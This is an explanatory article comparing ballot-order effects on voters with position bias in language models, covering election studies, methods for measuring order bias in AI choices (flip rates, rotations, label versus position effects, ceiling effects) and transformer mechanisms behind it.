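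Meredith and Salant suggest two alternative explanations. Voters' standards may change as they read, or their attention may be strongest at the top of the ballot, weaker in the middle and somewhat stronger again at the end.

### Looking for reasons to support a candidate

The psychologist Jon Krosnick has proposed a reason why early names would get more attention. People considering an option usually search their memory for reasons to choose it before they look for reasons to reject it, a habit called confirmatory search. In Miller and Krosnick's account, voters think less about each successive candidate because they get tired and their short-term memory fills with thoughts about earlier ones. They therefore come up with more reasons to support Cohen than Williams, even if they know equally little about both.

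Unlike a satisficer, this voter may read all the names. That explains how Garcia can fall behind Cohen when the voter still has a vote to give. However, growing fatigue should produce a steady decline down the list, and in the two-seat races almost all the loss between first and third place came between first and second.

The theory can also predict the opposite effect. If voters can think only of reasons against the candidates, the first name attracts the most objections and the last name benefits. Johnson and Miles (2011), in *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, object that nobody has specified when voters switch between looking for reasons for and against candidates. Without such a rule, the theory can explain an advantage for either the first or the last name.

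Confirmatory search depends on knowing something about the candidates, so people who know nothing about them shouldn't favour the first one for this reason. To test this, Johnson and Miles made up six parties with meaningless names, such as the CTN Party and the XBJ Party, and asked 720 students at Coventry University to vote for one and to guess if unsure. Each student saw the names in a different one of the 720 possible orders.

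The first name had no advantage. The parties in first and last place got significantly fewer votes than those in second, third and fourth. The students also favoured some names regardless of their position on the list. CTN won the most votes, and the three parties whose names came first in the alphabet received 457 votes against 263 for the other three. The particular letters may have mattered more than their place in the alphabet, however. When another 720 students chose among six real British parties, position had no detectable effect.

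This fits confirmatory search, which needs at least a little information. It fits less well with Miller and Krosnick's other suggestion, that voters who know nothing settle for the first name because they can see nothing wrong with it. But guessing among nonsense letters may have little in common with voting. People who try to pick at random may avoid the ends of a list because they seem too obvious, whereas a voter at the end of a long ballot mainly wants to finish. Real names also offer hints about sex and ethnic background. Miller and Krosnick also cite a 1954 experiment in which people guessed the answers to questions that the experimenter had only imagined. The participants tended to pick the first options, so guessing doesn't always lead people to avoid the top of a list.

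*The impact of candidate name order on election outcomes in North Dakota* covers 31 general elections in that state, including every statewide race with two candidates between 2000 and 2006. The first name had an advantage in 80% of the contests. Fatigue is a poor explanation for an effect in such short lists, because reading a second name takes hardly any effort. The paper points to ambivalence as well as lack of information. As Krosnick has suggested, some voters may be torn between the candidates, and a slight bias towards the first name could be enough to decide their vote.

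### Lists that people read and lists that people hear

Survey researchers find that the direction of an order effect depends on whether people see or hear the options. Miller and Krosnick report that dozens of experiments with visual lists nearly always found a bias towards the early options. Students, for example, answer a multiple-choice question correctly more often when the right answer comes first. When people hear the options, they overwhelmingly favour the last one.

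The usual explanation is that a reader can linger on the first option, while a listener has to keep up with the speaker and finishes with the last option freshest in memory. Voters read printed ballots, so this research would predict the advantage of the first name. Voters who listen to an audio ballot should lean towards the last name instead.

Memory alone does little to explain the first name's advantage, because a printed list stays in view and voters don't have to remember it. Memory may help explain the smaller gain for the last name in California's longer lists, since voters have read that name most recently. But the last name may also gain because the end of a printed list is easy to notice, and researchers can't separate these two explanations using election returns.

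### Order as a clue

Some voters may choose by position because they take it as a clue to a candidate's party. In 2016, North Carolina's presidential ballot showed party labels and listed Donald Trump above Hillary Clinton. Further down, a race for the state Supreme Court had no labels, and a random draw had put Michael Morgan, whom the Democrats endorsed, above the Republican Robert Edmunds. Republicans and Democrats who assumed that the parties appeared in the same order throughout the ballot would have voted for the other side's candidate by mistake.

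In *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (2025), Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues studied 13 of the state's judicial races without party labels, held between 2004 and 2016. Six of these listed the parties' candidates in the opposite order to the presidential race. This reversal helped a party's candidate where the party was weak and hurt the candidate where it was strong, as it would if supporters of both parties were choosing the wrong candidate. If voters had favoured the first name, it would have gained in Democratic and Republican areas alike.

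The reversed order misled an estimated 11.8% of Democrats and 15.4% of Republicans among voters who choose judges by party. The mistakes largely cancelled out across the state, so the average effect on a candidate's vote was close to zero. Measuring only the average would have missed these mistakes. In another 13 judicial races, which did have party labels, reversing the order made no detectable difference.

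The exact percentages are uncertain. Arlotto and colleagues had 37,690 precinct results, but from only 13 races, and their 95% intervals run from 4% to about 20% for Democrats and from about 8% to 23% for Republicans. The estimates also describe a hypothetical precinct where everyone backs the same party for president. But fatigue and attention do not easily explain the direction of the effect. This kind of inference can help the second name as easily as the first, depending on where the voter's party was listed higher up the ballot.

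### Campaigns that react to the draw

A candidate who draws first place may also campaign differently. *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position* (Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz, 2020) studied Colombia's 2015 local council elections, where a lottery in each municipality sets the order of the party lists about three months before the vote. Lists in the top row gained 0.9 percentage points of the vote. They also raised and spent about 12% more money.

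Spending was similar before the lottery and differed only in the weeks just before the election. Most of the extra money came from the candidates themselves. Where voters could choose individual candidates within a party's list, candidates in the middle and lower places increased their spending, while the well-known candidates at the top did not. Gulzar and colleagues interpret this as strategic, since a small boost to the party matters most to candidates who aren't already confident of a seat.

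They calculate that the extra spending could account for about 0.25 of the 0.9 points, but acknowledge that this is speculative. The lottery assigned ballot positions but not money, and the calculation relies on a correlation between spending and votes that could have other causes.

In nine of 12 earlier studies that Gulzar and colleagues checked, campaigns had time to respond to the ballot order. The same may be true in California, although Ho and Imai thought campaigns there were unlikely to react because the draw is so late. Firoozi and Carney put the draw 82 days before the election, which gives campaigns nearly as long as they have in Colombia. In local races, where every voter sees the same order, the candidate listed first has time and a reason to spend more.

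However, campaigns can't be responsible for the whole effect. The first name also gained votes in New York City and Ohio, where the order changed from one small precinct to the next and planning a campaign around it would have made little sense.

### Ranked ballots and the donkey vote

In elections for the Australian House of Representatives, voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate. Some people write 1, 2, 3 and so on down the page, which Australians call a donkey vote. Each of these votes gives the candidate at the top a first preference.

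Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, treats the donkey vote as one example of pattern ranking, in which voters fill in a shape on the ballot regardless of their preferences. On some American ranked ballots, which have a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank, a donkey vote (1, 2, 3, 4) makes a diagonal line. The ranking 2, 1, 3, 4 makes a line that bends once, and 1, 3, 2, 4 makes a zigzag. Atsusaka distinguishes pattern ranking from a position effect, in which a particular candidate does better or worse because of where they are listed.

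A survey can detect pattern ranking by shuffling the names separately for each person. Suppose there are four names, and someone's favourite is Cohen. They will write a 1 in the top row only when the shuffle puts Cohen there. The same applies to every other preference, so each of the 24 possible sequences should appear in about 4.2% of answers, however popular one candidate is. If 1, 2, 3, 4 appears much more often, some people are probably following the pattern.

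Atsusaka ran such surveys before the 2022 elections in Alaska and Oakland. About 91% of the estimated position effects were not statistically significant, and the others showed no consistent direction. This is fairly weak evidence that position effects are absent, since only 354 people took part in Alaska and 258 in Oakland. The evidence for pattern ranking was stronger. In the Alaskan surveys, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 was far more common than expected. Alaskan respondents also ranked the candidates twice, and about a third wrote the same sequence both times, although hardly any of them saw the names in the same order both times.

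The effect was smaller in the real election. Alaska rotates the order of names across 40 districts, so Atsusaka could compare how often voters ranked the Senate candidates in a given order in districts whose ballots listed them that way and in districts whose ballots didn't. The difference suggests that donkey votes made up between 0.6% and 3% of ballots that ranked all four candidates. Randomising the order would spread these votes among the candidates, but the rankings still wouldn't reflect voters' preferences.

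### Which explanations can work together

Researchers can use Bavaria's state elections to test several explanations at once. Voters choose one candidate from a party's regional list, which can have up to 60 names. Many of those candidates also stand in a local constituency, where the list leaves them out and everyone below them moves up one place. The same person may therefore be fourth in most constituencies and third in another.

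In *Cue-Taking, Satisficing, or Both?*, Däubler and Rudolph (2020) used these changes in the 2003, 2008 and 2013 elections to compare four kinds of voter. The first judges candidates only on their merits (called "appeal" in the paper), the second looks only at rank, the third is an ordinary satisficer, and the fourth is a satisficer who also counts a high rank in a candidate's favour. The four should respond differently when a name disappears.

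| Prediction | Appeal only | Rank only | Satisficing | Satisficing and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving up a place wins votes in itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The proportional gain depends on the starting rank | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| The appeal of a rival removed from above matters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The appeal of a rival removed from below matters | Yes | No | No | No |

The results fit the last column best. Moving from second to first place on the ballot more than quadrupled a candidate's share of the party's vote, while moving up from 15th added about 14%. Candidates also did better when the rivals listed above them were less appealing, but the appeal of those below made no consistent difference. One would expect this pattern if many voters read from the top and stopped before the end.

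So satisficing fails to explain the order effect in California's multi-seat races but helps explain Bavaria's. Ballot length could be one reason, since few people will read 60 names to cast one vote, whereas reading five takes a few seconds. Another could be that Bavarian parties rank their own candidates, which gives voters good reason to treat first place as a recommendation. California sets the order by lottery, so a voter there would be wrong to do the same.

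For short ballots without party labels, uneven attention is the most plausible main cause. It is consistent with the first name outperforming the second even when the voter has votes to spare, and with a small gain at the end of the list. Confirmatory search may turn that attention into support, but election returns don't record what voters were thinking. A minority of voters who choose almost any first name would add to the effect, as would campaigns that know the order early enough to act on it. Inferences from party order are separate because they can move votes towards any position on the ballot.

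## How order bias is measured in AI choices

To measure order bias well, researchers show a model every option in every position, then report how often its choice changes and which position it picks more often. Many published tests use a single order, which can't separate position bias from the merit of the options, or report only one of these results, which can hide many answers that depend on order. Even a well-designed test may detect no bias if its questions are too easy.

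### What counts as position bias

Suppose a question has $K$ options, and let $P(o \mid \pi)$ be the probability that a model picks option $o$ when the list has order $\pi$. Order has no effect on that question if

$$P(o \mid \pi) = P(o \mid \pi')$$

for every option and every pair of orders.

Position bias is a pattern across many questions. Take a set of orders in which each option holds each position equally often, and let $f(r)$ be the share of all the model's answers that fall on position $r$. A model that ignored the order would give each position a share of $1/K$, so its bias towards position $r$ is

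$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K}$$

If a model picks the first-listed of two products 59% of the time, it has a bias of nine percentage points towards first place.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out that a model whose probabilities never change with the order of the options can't have a position bias, but a model with no position bias overall can still be sensitive to order. It may lean towards the first option on some questions and the last on others, so its average bias is zero even though the order still decides many answers.

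Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer in each position in turn and define position bias as the gap between the model's best and worst accuracy. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the gap was 15.3 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when both answered without reasoning first. This measure requires a correct answer, so it can't be used for a choice between two equally good pairs of headphones. The gap also can't be negative, so chance alone will produce a small one.

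### Merit, chance and missed facts

When a test shows the options in only one order, a model choosing on merit can appear to have a position bias, and a model with a strong position bias can appear knowledgeable. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four options from Ukrainian judges' exam questions but hid the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2%, while random guessing would score 25%. But it answered A to 92% of the questions, and A was correct in 29% of them. That habit alone would have given it a score of 28.7%.

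To separate habit from knowledge, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each slot in turn. If a model ignores what the options say and picks slot $j$ with probability $q_j$, it will be right with probability $q_j$ when the correct answer is in that slot. The four accuracies then add up to one, however strong the model's preference:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer in slot } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

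If a model's accuracies for the four positions of the correct answer add up to more than one, the excess comes from the content of the options. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, so it strongly preferred the end of the list. Its four accuracies added up to 1.43, so it also recognised some correct answers. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 2.01, and it chose the four positions almost equally often.

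A model's choice can also change by chance, so researchers need to repeat the same order as well as change it. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero produced 80 different texts. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model to repeat political science studies. Repeating 493 identical comparisons changed the winner in 1.4% of them, while reversing the order changed it in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Most of the changes after reversal were therefore probably due to the order.

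In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked three recent OpenAI models a set of MMLU questions with the answer options in four orders, and repeated the first order once. Two of the models changed their answers about as often when the order was repeated as when it was different.

| Model | Answers that changed when the order stayed the same | Answers that changed when the order changed |
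|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only Luna's difference was too large to be explained by chance. Luna changed its answer at least once across the four orders on 34.2% of the questions. The test can't show how many of those changes were due to the order, but without the repeated run, a researcher could easily have attributed all of them to position.

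*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a less reliable way to rule out position bias. When it shuffled the options in questions from the American law school admission test, small models' results changed on 25–30% of the items. The models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which the paper attributes to chance. But a random shuffle moves the correct answer into a favoured slot about as often as out of one, so position bias would also produce roughly equal gains and losses. Running the original order twice would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

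A model may also miss a fact because of where it appears in a long text. He et al. distinguish this problem, known as "lost in the middle", from a preference among options. Suppose a shopping assistant reads 20 long product pages and misses the battery life on the tenth. The order of the pages has affected its choice, but because it overlooked a fact rather than because it favoured a place in the list. Asking it to state each product's battery life before it chooses would help to distinguish the two problems.

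Li and colleagues tested this separately by giving models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moving that document between five positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points. The pattern also depends on the length of the text. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that models had the most trouble with facts in the middle when the text filled up to half of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. In longer texts, models did better the closer the fact was to the end. Results about missed facts in long documents are therefore weak evidence of how a model chooses from a short list.

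### Test designs and their ballot counterparts

The simplest design is the swap test, in which a model chooses between the same two options twice, with their order reversed the second time. If the model picks the same slot both times, its choice has flipped from one option to the other. Elections have no direct equivalent. The closest is Atsusaka's Alaskan survey, in which people ranked the same candidates twice.

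For longer lists, researchers can rotate the options through all $K$ positions, which takes $K$ prompts. Ohio and New York City rotate names through their precincts in much the same way, but each precinct uses only one order, while a model can be tested on all of them. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, and offered heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. The model picked heat, so a test with only this order would have marked it correct. As they rotated the list, it picked electrical, then solar, then light, because it chose whichever option came first.

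A rotation has to be complete so that each option appears equally often in each position. Otherwise, the imbalance could by itself create an apparent position effect. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) therefore drops any question that is missing one of its three rotations.

Rotation also leaves most orders untested. The full design uses all $K!$ orders, as Johnson and Miles did with their six invented parties. That takes 24 prompts for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orders for eight models on four-option questions. The models changed their answer on 47.2% of questions on average, compared with 37.7% when only the four rotations were counted. The two methods ranked the results almost identically. Rotation is therefore good enough for comparing models, but an answer that stays the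 same in every rotation may still change in another order.

Researchers may not need to try many orders if they only want a stable average. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judge models that choose a score from a list of descriptions. Among the models that improved when the researchers averaged their scores over ten orders of the list, about two-thirds of the gain came from the first three orders.

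The last design draws a new random order for each query and uses a regression to separate the effect of position from the appeal of each option. It resembles Meredith and Salant's study of California's local races, where each election brought a new draw of the alphabet, and it also suits shopping pages with many products. A common version of the regression is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{v_i + \beta_{r(i)}}}{\sum_j e^{v_j + \beta_{r(j)}}}$$

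where $P_i$ is the probability that the model picks option $i$, $v_i$ is the option's appeal, $r(i)$ is its position and $\beta_{r(i)}$ is the bonus for that position.

Suppose a model picks one pair of headphones 70% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. Let $v$ be that pair's advantage in appeal over its rival and $\beta$ the bonus for first place. Then

$$v + \beta = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85 \qquad\qquad v - \beta = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx -0.20$$

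which gives $v \approx 0.32$ and $\beta \approx 0.52$. The model does prefer this pair, but first place counts for more than the difference between the products. If the two pairs were equally appealing, the first would win about 63% of the time.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shows how small a bias this design can detect. It gave models scenarios about nuclear escalation with five possible responses and shuffled the responses on every run. Across 29,580 answers, Claude picked the first response 22.1% of the time, when an even spread would give 20%. Chance would almost never produce such uneven counts in a sample of that size. The simple test is valid here because the order was drawn separately for each run, whereas in Ho and Imai's study one draw fixed the order in all 80 districts. The result is an average, so it doesn't identify which answers depended on the order.

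### Why one number misleads

Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, whichever came first in 24, and whichever came second in six. Its flip rate is 30%. It picks the first answer once in each of the 70 stable pairs and twice in each of the 24 pairs where it favours the first slot, for a total of 118 of the 200 choices, or 59%.

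Another judge flips on only 18 pairs, always towards the first slot. It also chooses the first slot 118 times, once for each of its 82 stable pairs and twice for each of its 18 flips. The table adds a model that always picks the first slot and one that chooses at random.

| Model | Stable pairs | Flips towards first | Flips towards second | Flip rate | First slot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
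| Judge with mixed flips | 70 | 24 | 6 | 30% | 59% |
| Judge with one-way flips | 82 | 18 | 0 | 18% | 59% |
| Always picks first | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random (average) | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

The two judges have the same overall lean, but the one with mixed flips gives many more answers that depend on the order. The other judge's flips are less frequent but all go one way, so anyone who controls the order knows how to exploit them.

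Ok and colleagues turned this into an exact formula. Researchers often summarise bias by how unevenly a model's answers fall on the positions, measured as a standard deviation. In a balanced test, a stable question contributes equally to every position, so only the questions that flip can make the total uneven. The pooled score is therefore the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the flipped answers:

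$$\text{pooled score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{lopsidedness}$$

The judge with mixed flips gives 80% of its flipped answers to the first slot and 20% to the second, a split with a standard deviation of 0.30. For the judge with one-way flips, the split is 100% to 0% and the standard deviation is 0.50. Their pooled scores are 0.30 × 0.30 and 0.18 × 0.50, both 0.09.

Across 41 openly available models and 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models had lower flip rates. Lopsidedness was only weakly related to accuracy and followed the models' preferences for particular letters. The pooled score can therefore give the wrong impression of progress. When they compared models before and after extra training to follow instructions, the pooled score and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of cases. The figure was about 16%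 when they counted only changes too large to be chance.

Changing the order of options can alter many of a model's individual responses while barely changing its overall rates. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, asked models to choose the image that best fitted a request. One model with eight billion parameters picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, close to the 27.8% expected if it favored no position. Yet it changed its choice on 43% of requests when Seo rotated the order of the images. In the Korean study, using one fixed order changed the model's overall refusal rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of questions switched between an answer and a refusal.

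The flip rate alone can also mislead. The two political science studies in *JEV versus LLMs* had almost the same flip rates, but the model leaned towards the second option in one and had almost no overall lean in the other. To check whether a lean is real, a researcher can look only at the flips and compare how many went each way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 24 to six would occur about once in 700 tests.

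Balanced orders can also mislead researchers who count how often a model picks each option instead of each position. A model that always picks whichever of two products is listed first will pick each one exactly half the time, so it looks indifferent between them even though the order decided every choice. A model that chooses at random also picks each product about 50% of the time, but its flip rate is about 50%, compared with 100% for the model that always picks the first product.

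Order bias is especially easy to miss in tests of opinions and values because they have no correct answers to reveal it. In Didenko and colleagues' test of cultural values, a model's score is the share of its answers on one side of a question. If the option orders were balanced, a model that always picked the first option would score 50% and seem to hold moderate views. Didenko and colleagues also cite Dominguez-Olmedo and others, who found that models' survey answers looked close to random after correcting for order and labels. The models may have had no settled opinions, or position and labels may have determined most of their answers.

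### The letter or the place

The first option is usually labeled A, so an ordinary swap test measures position bias and label bias together. To separate the two biases when an AI chooses between two pairs of headphones, a researcher needs four prompts, so that each pair appears first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attribute most of the bias to the letters that label the options. They studied 20 models that are now several generations old. Moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-30B on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. To find the cause, they first shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labeled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. They then removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an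 option.

One study measured bias by how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the letters in their normal order, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with no letters. The model's preference seemed to follow the letters when they were shuffled and to largely disappear when they were removed.

However, removing the letters also changes the task, because the model has to write out or score a whole answer instead of a single letter. That change could explain some of the improvement. The result also varied between models. Much of the bias remained in LLaMA-30B, and in Llama 2 70B it rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

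Ovcharov, by contrast, describes the bias on legal questions as "positional first and token-dependent second", meaning that position matters more than the labels. With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with numbers. Labels had a larger effect on the last slot, which it picked from 31.0% of the time with numbers to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters. But A and 1 both start a familiar series, so the model could be avoiding first labels as well as first places.

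Seo's image study separates the effect of position from the effect of letter labels by replacing the letters with two-character codes that have no natural order. A model with four billion parameters picked the first image in 48.8% of calls with letters and 51.8% with codes, so the letters can't explain its preference. This is the clearest evidence for a pure position bias, though it comes from one small model choosing between images.

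Worked examples in the prompt can also add bias. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote questions and answers out of random words and marked one answer to each question as correct at random, so an unbiased model should score about 25%. Each prompt began with five solved examples whose correct answers were in the same position as the answer to the test question. Some models scored above 95% by following that pattern. The researchers then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer. Several models fell close to 25%, although others still scored around 50%. On real benchmarks, the same change cut the variance in accuracy across orders by about two-thirds. The change altered both the labels and the form of the answer, as in the older study.

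The evidence doesn't support a single cause for all models. Option letters probably explain much of the bias in the older models, but position matters more in the two 2026 studies that varied the labels without changing the rest of the task. Most other results called position bias come from tests in which A always came first, so they may include some label bias.

### When the questions are too easy

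A model that knows the answer will usually give it in any order, much as voters with a firm favourite will find that name anywhere on the ballot. High accuracy therefore leaves little room for an order effect to show. Ok and colleagues derive the limit. If a model answers each question in $K$ orders with average accuracy $A$, then

$$\text{flip rate} \le K(1-A)$$

because every question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 98% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them, however biased it would be when unsure.

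On the law school admission test, GPT-5 got 76 of 77 questions right with the options in their original order. After the options were shuffled, it got 75 of those 76 right, so at most two of its answers could have changed. The lack of a significant difference between the two orders is almost no evidence about how order would affect GPT-5's choice between two similar products.

To find when tests can detect position bias, Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four models on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order. The study made 24,000 calls and could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on the standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that a null result there should be read as "not measurable, not unbiased". The upper limit depends partly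 on the size of the test, however, because a larger test could detect smaller effects. The number of calls implies that this one used about 50 questions per subject.

Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias, but much of their evidence comes from MMLU and its translations. Their results also suggest that option order can still affect a model in other languages even if it looks almost unbiased in English. When asked to reason briefly before answering, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points between its best and worst positions in English and 20.8 points in Chinese.

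Researchers can get around the ceiling by asking harder questions. They can also look at the model's probabilities, since a different order might lower the correct answer's probability from 99% to 70% without changing the model's choice. But Didenko and colleagues note that companies rarely provide these probabilities for their commercial models. A third method is to use options of nearly equal merit, where order can have the most influence. Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. For a shopping assistant, a test with closely matched products is therefore more informative than an exam on which the model scores 98%.

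## Why language models favour a position

Position bias in language models has at least two sources. The design of the network gives extra influence to text at the start of a prompt and, for different reasons, at the end. Training shapes how that influence affects a model's choices, and probably accounts for much of the difference between models. Most explanations of voters' behaviour don't apply directly to models, because a model normally processes the whole list before it answers and doesn't get tired.

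### Information flows one way

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises those numbers in a series of layers. Attention is the step where tokens exchange information. In "the battery is new and it lasts 40 hours", for example, attention lets "it" pick up information from "battery". The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

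$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The sum stops at $i$ because a causal mask blocks everything later in the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why designers use one. During training, the model has to predict each next token, and without the mask it could simply copy the answer from the text ahead.

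When a prompt describes two pairs of headphones, a language model can use the first description when processing the second, but not the reverse. It can use both full descriptions only when processing the text that follows them, including the point where its answer begins.

A causal mask, which lets each token draw only on the text before it, can greatly affect a model's answers. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 small models reading comprehension questions with four options. The models answered 69.3% correctly on average when the passage came before the question and options. When it came after them, they averaged 54.5%, about the same as with no passage. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT, showed almost no difference between the two orders.

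To check the cause, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but stopped the models from using it when processing the options, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. They also ruled out forgetting, since the models could repeat the options just as accurately in the worse order. Their case against training as the cause is weaker, because although they found similar gaps in models before and after training to follow instructions, both versions had already learned from the same ordinary text, which may favour one order.

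In this experiment, putting the passage last lowered scores by 22.4 points when the correct answer was A, but by only 9.9 points when it was D, the option next to the passage. The experiment moved the passage rather than the options, so it doesn't measure position bias directly.

### Why extra layers favour the start

Suppose a prompt contains only the five school board names, each name is one token, and every token gives equal weight to itself and each token before it. After one layer, the final token (Williams) has drawn 20% of its information from each name. In the second layer it draws equally on the same five tokens, but half of the information in Garcia's token now comes from Cohen, as does a third of the information in Li's. Cohen's share of the final token's information therefore grows with each layer.

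| Share of the final token's information | Cohen | Garcia | Li | Tawa | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two layers | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| Three layers | 67% | 21% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Three layers, each token keeping half its own information | 33% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 22% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this result. They don't assume equal weights, only that the network's weights stay within certain limits. After $t$ layers, the share that comes from token $j$ is at most

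$$C\,(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon)^t$$

for every token after the first, where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks faster for later tokens, and with enough layers nearly all the information comes from the first token, whatever the text says.

However, the proof covers networks that consist only of attention, and real transformers have other parts. The theorem is also about the first token in the whole prompt, which usually belongs to the instructions, so it doesn't show that a model will prefer the first product on a list. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* says the researchers found "the root cause" of position bias, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

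Common position encodings, by contrast, favour the last options. They give the model each token's position, but they also give more weight to nearby tokens, and the last options are nearest to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. One type subtracts a fixed amount from the attention score for each token of distance. Another, called RoPE, rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, which usually has a weaker effect.

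Wu and colleagues show that layers and encodings compete. With the subtracting type, the most influential token is roughly

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back from the end. If $m$ is 0.5, that is about three tokens back after two layers and 15 after ten. A stronger encoding moves the peak towards the end, while more layers move it towards the start.

They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. The match was equally likely to be in any place, so the training data favoured none. To test for bias, they put identical items in two places, gave the correct label to either the earlier or the later one, and compared accuracy. The networks were more accurate when the earlier item had the correct label, and the gap widened as layers were added. They showed the "lost in the middle" pattern, with accuracy highest at both ends and lowest in the middle,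 only when the training data favoured the first and last places.

### What pulls towards the end

If the theorem fully described real models, the largest ones would attend almost entirely to the first token. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't do this and leave the discrepancy as an open problem.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains this with residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them. In the last row of the table, where each token keeps half its own information, Williams's share rises from 1% to 22% and the names in the middle have the least influence.

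Residual connections in real models carry forward different amounts of the input at different layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured those amounts in ten models and used them to predict how much each position influences the next word. The average prediction error fell from 0.62 without residual connections to 0.09 with them, where zero is a perfect match. This is strong evidence about influence, but the researchers leave the connection between influence and task performance for future work.

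In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found the same U-shaped pattern of influence in an untrained 24-layer network. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, and the pattern was still there in the trained version. Wu and colleagues saw a U shape only after training on data that favoured both ends, which seems to contradict this result, but their networks had no residual connections and they measured accuracy instead of influence.

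A list of products usually sits in the middle of a prompt, so a pattern across the whole prompt may not help much in predicting which product benefits from its position. Chowdhury reports smaller U-shaped patterns between document boundaries, which suggests that the first and last products in a list could also gain influence. The evidence for this comes mainly from one small model.

Models that score options directly, instead of writing an answer word by word, can also have a position bias. *Maya a1* (2026) examines one such model, Laya. According to a comment in Laya's code, the scores of five identical options differed by 3.59 depending on their position. If those scores were converted to probabilities with the formula language models use to choose words, at a temperature of 1, the option in the best position would be about 36 times as likely to be chosen as the one in the worst.

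### What training adds

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch on memory tasks that psychologists use with people. Each model saw a list of 64 nouns. Models that had to repeat the whole list in any order tended to start with the first items, while models that had to repeat only the last few did best on the most recent ones. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks best recalled the beginning and end of the list.

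What the task rewarded directly explains the late advantage but not the early one, since repeating the whole list gives every item equal importance. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the early advantage to the combination of that task and a network that reads in one direction. T5, which can read the list in both directions, learned the same task without favouring the start. An older kind of network that reads in order but has no causal attention did favour the start. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) also found an early advantage in models that keep a running summary of the text instead of using transformer attention. A causal mask is therefore only one way to produce primacy.

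Later training can create a bias by making some answers more common than others. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They trained some versions on questions with two options and others on questions with ten, then tested them on ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly from A to J.

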